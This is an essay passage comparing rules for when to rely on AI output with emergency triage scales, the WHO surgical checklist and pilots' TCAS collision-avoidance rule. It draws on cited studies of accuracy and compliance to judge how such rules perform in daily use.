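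When a medical rule does badly in a new setting, Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to adjust it with the new data instead of starting again. An organisation could likewise drop or add a question after a model update, then test the changed rule on outputs it didn't use to make the change.

X-rays detect fractures much more reliably than people detect errors in text. A triage rule for AI therefore needs to come with a good way to check the output, such as opening a particular page, and a trial has to test the rule and the check together.

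The ankle rules also apply to one narrow problem. Stiell and colleagues warn that they may be unreliable for patients who are drunk, have other painful injuries or don't share a language with the doctor. A chart that covers every use of ChatGPT is more like a single rule for all of medicine. Even if it worked for benefits questions, that would be little evidence that it worked for computer code or drug doses. Some questions, such as which day centre to choose, have no reference standard to test the chart against.

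In other respects, AI is easier to study than injuries. Researchers can put the same 2,000 questions to every new model, but they can't repeat a patient's injury to test a new rule. No one is harmed if only researchers see the model's answers. However, better models make fewer mistakes. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would make only about 20 errors on those questions, too few to show whether the rule still works.

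## Triage scales, checklists and cockpit rules: what happens in daily use

Charts about when to rely on AI have hardly any record of daily use, but rules in hospitals and cockpits do. Nurses use a scale to decide which patients to see first, surgical teams use a checklist for each operation, and pilots have a rule for when to follow a machine's instructions.

### Sorting patients by urgency

American emergency doctors and nurses developed the Emergency Severity Index in 1998, and most emergency departments in the United States now use it. It sorts patients into five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. The nurse answers up to four questions, which Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) set out in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*:

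1. Does the patient need immediate life-saving treatment? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. If not, is it unsafe for the patient to wait, for example because of confusion or severe pain? If so, the patient is level 2.
3. If not, how many kinds of resource will the patient need, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous drugs? A patient who needs none is level 5, and one who needs a single kind is level 4.
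4. If the patient needs two or more, are vital signs such as heart rate normal? If so, the patient is level 3. If not, the nurse considers level 2.

The third question requires a forecast, because the nurse has to predict what a doctor will order.

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California. That was too many records to review by hand, so Sax and colleagues wrote definitions of mistriage that a computer could apply to what happened later in each visit.

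| Level the nurse chose | Undertriage if the patient | Overtriage if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Used fewer than two kinds of resource and had no critical treatment |
| 2 | Had life-saving treatment within an hour of arrival | Used fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | Had critical treatment at any time | Used fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | Used two or more kinds of resource, had any treatment on the researchers' list, or went into hospital | Used no resources |
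| 5 | Used any resource, had any treatment on the list, or went into hospital | Not possible |

Clinicians then reviewed 200 records without seeing the computer's verdicts, and agreed with 96% of them.

By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. The undertriage rate is low only because few patients are in danger. Of the patients who later had critical treatment, nurses had put 65.9% in level 1 or 2, so they missed about a third. A triage rule for AI could also look safer than it is if an organisation counted missed errors as a share of all outputs rather than of the wrong ones.

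The definitions also rely on hindsight. If a patient seems stable on arrival and needs a ventilator three hours later, a nurse who chose level 3 has undertriaged, even if there was no visible sign of trouble. If a nurse expects a doctor to order blood tests and an X-ray, and the doctor orders only the X-ray, the nurse has overtriaged. Some of the 32% are therefore reasonable forecasts that turned out wrong. Sax and colleagues think that about two thirds of the undertriage may have been less clinically important.

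Jordi and colleagues avoided hindsight by giving 69 Swiss nurses 30 written cases with official answers. The nurses could consult a printed copy of the scale but chose the right triage level only 59.6% of the time. JournalFeed's *ESI* reports almost the same accuracy, 59%, for 87 nurses in the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil.

The Swiss nurses undertriaged twice as often as they overtriaged, the reverse of the pattern in California. The mix of cases probably explains part of the difference. Level 1 cases can only be undertriaged, because no level is more urgent. They made up a fifth of the written cases, but nurses in California assigned level 1 in only 0.6% of visits.

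The Swiss nurses agreed with each other much more than with the official answers. Their agreement with each other was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger disagreements count more. In one case, a patient with chronic lung disease had a fever and was short of breath. The official answer was level 1, but 68 of the 69 nurses chose a less urgent level. After the test, 78% of the nurses were confident in their ratings.

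The scale did better in other research. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 studies and found that the scale flagged about 82% of patients who died soon afterwards or went into intensive care. For deaths, the figure in individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%. These were validation studies, so they did not compare nurses with and without the scale.

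The scale may also do worse on patients unlike those its designers had in mind. Researchers in Chicago studied 74,564 emergency visits by children with mental or behavioural health problems and found that nurses overtriaged 57% of them, according to *Two-thirds of pediatric mental health triage scores inaccurate* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The scale counts X-rays and intravenous drugs, so it may suit physical illness better.

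Records of daily use can show how to improve a rule. In California, many of the undertriaged level 3 patients later received concentrated glucose, a treatment for low blood sugar. More than half of the patients given glucose were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug, so Sax and colleagues suggest alerting the nurse when a patient takes such drugs. Their study did not cover the new version of the scale, which came out in 2023.

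Mistriage does not always delay care. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients from the same hospitals. When nurses undertriaged patients with a tear in the body's main artery, doctors ordered the crucial scan after about 46 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for correctly triaged patients. For patients with one serious kind of heart attack, undertriage changed the time to an electrocardiogram, the crucial test, by less than a minute. All 21 hospitals have a procedure for triage nurses to get this test done quickly, so the triage level matters much less.

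An organisation could protect its AI users in the same way, for example by having software check every benefit figure against the official rates, whether or not the user trusts the answer. But a doctor will eventually see even an undertriaged patient, unless the patient leaves, whereas perhaps no one will look again at a chatbot's answer once the carer has accepted it.

### The surgical checklist

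In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety* describes two ways the checklist could help. It prompts particular actions, such as giving antibiotics in time to prevent infection, and it may improve communication within the team.

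Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing about 3,700 patients before its introduction with about 4,000 afterwards. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario after the province required hospitals to report whether they used a checklist. The study compared more than 200,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted one.

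| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

*Surgical checklists* reports that deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36% in the first study. In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant. The odds of death there fell by an estimated 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That range is consistent with a modest benefit but rules out a halving of deaths.

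The studies' designs may explain part of the difference. Both compared patients before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, without a control group of hospitals that didn't adopt it. In the eight hospitals, staff knew researchers were watching them, and other improvements could have happened at the same time. The Ontario researchers used administrative records, which may miss complications but are unlikely to miss many deaths.

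Poor adherence is another possible explanation. A hospital can require a checklist and record it as completed even if a nurse read out the items to colleagues who were busy with something else. The eight hospitals had volunteered for a study and had help introducing the checklist, so their teams may have used it more seriously. If so, the Ontario result measures the effect of a government requiring a checklist, which may be smaller than the effect of using one carefully.

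Patients in Ontario also started with about half the risk of death. That alone would not hide a 47% reduction, because 200,000 operations are enough to detect a fall from 0.71% to 0.38%. But if Ontario's teams already gave antibiotics on time and confirmed which operation they were doing, the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, from a Chilean teaching hospital where the odds of death fell by almost 30%, similarly suggests that the checklist may reveal which hospitals have not yet reached high standards.

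Results from Scotland don't fit that explanation well, because it is also a rich country with modern hospitals. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study by Ramsay and colleagues of all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014, in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Deaths among other patients did not fall similarly, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely cause. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and other parts of the programme may account for some or all of the fall.

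Poor adherence and good existing practice both seem plausible explanations for the Ontario result, and it isn't clear from the data how much each contributed. An employer therefore can't assume that a chart for AI use works because every employee has ticked it, and should expect little from it where people already check well. The items on the surgical checklist are also hard to imitate in such a chart, because giving antibiotics on time prevents infections, while ticking "I have verified this" does not correct a wrong answer.

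### Obeying the machine in the cockpit

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. It sends signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate whether any will come dangerously close. If one might, the system first alerts the pilots. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

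Pilots have almost no time to think. According to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, the system's calculations assume that a pilot starts responding to the first instruction within five seconds.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller handling them noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the cargo crew received one to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS, the Russian crew followed the controller, and the aircraft collided as both descended, killing all 71 people on board.

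A rule putting either TCAS or the controller first would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. If both had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If both had obeyed only the controller, the cargo jet would have stayed level while the Russian jet descended. The rules at the time were unclear and partly contradictory, so each crew could believe it was doing the right thing.

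International authorities then clarified the rule. *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, guidance from IATA (the airlines' trade association) and EUROCONTROL (Europe's air traffic organisation), states that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

### How often pilots comply

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to measure how pilots respond to collision-avoidance advisories. It analysed 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and scored each response in two ways. The fixed method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory requires. The adjusted method also considers what the aircraft was doing before the advisory.

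The choice matters a great deal. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to descend. If the pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react and then responds with the expected force, three seconds later the aircraft will still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute. The adjusted method counts this as following the advisory. The fixed method doesn't, and may even count it as flying the wrong way. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* gives the results:

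| | Fixed method | Adjusted method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Followed after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Flew the opposite way after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Flew the opposite way after 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

The two methods give nearly the same compliance rate after 12 seconds, so "about half" is a fair summary. The figure of 34% flying the wrong way is probably much too high, as Michalski and Drozdowski suspect. Under the adjusted method, about another 30% of pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too little. Compliance with "climb" and "descend", though, never rose above 33% by either method.

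Pilots reported higher compliance than the radar study found. *TCAS RA Not Followed* describes a survey of 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15% of advisories. The survey and the radar study covered different flights, and a pilot who responded weakly might honestly report having complied. Still, an organisation that relied on staff to report whether they follow an AI chart could overestimate compliance in the same way.

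The most common reason in the survey, given for 45% of the advisories not followed, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. But the international pilots' association warns that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one on the display, according to FlightGlobal. A pilot who relies on seeing the wrong aircraft makes the same kind of mistake as someone who checks a Scottish benefit on an English page.

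Unclear wording has also caused errors. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus crew who heard "adjust vertical speed" during a climb and climbed much faster, nearly causing a collision. A later version of TCAS replaced that phrase with "level off", which tells the pilot what to do.

Compliance also depends on practice. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots train for some of the less common and more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the required manoeuvre, so that compliance depends less on a startled pilot's reactions.

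### Why a flat "follow it" is defensible there

For several reasons, the correct procedure in the cockpit is to obey a machine even against contrary evidence, which would count as automation bias in most of the AI experiments described earlier.

TCAS has one narrow task, and engineers can repeatedly simulate the same few kinds of encounter to measure how well it does. In the radar data, aircraft tended to pass farther apart when pilots complied, though there were too few close encounters for firm statistical conclusions. Checking the system's advice is also a poor option, because it uses up seconds the pilot needs for the manoeuvre, and a pilot who looks out of the window may see the wrong aircraft. A pilot who overrides the system can also cause a collision even when the other pilot responds correctly, as happened at Überlingen.

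Institutions also monitor how the rule works in use, so someone is likely to notice if the rule or its wording fails. Pilots practise their responses in simulators, EUROCONTROL collects reports of advisories and other incidents, and airlines can measure compliance from flight recordings. IATA planned to add the adjusted method's measures to its airline dashboard in 2025.

Hardly any of this is true of the carer's chatbot. It answers questions on every subject, nobody has measured its accuracy on the ones she asks, she has time to open the official page, and her safety doesn't depend on other users trusting it too. A flat rule would suit a narrow AI tool whose errors an organisation had measured and kept monitoring. The organisation should also measure how often people follow the rule, since even trained pilots facing a possible collision fully comply with theirs only about half the time.
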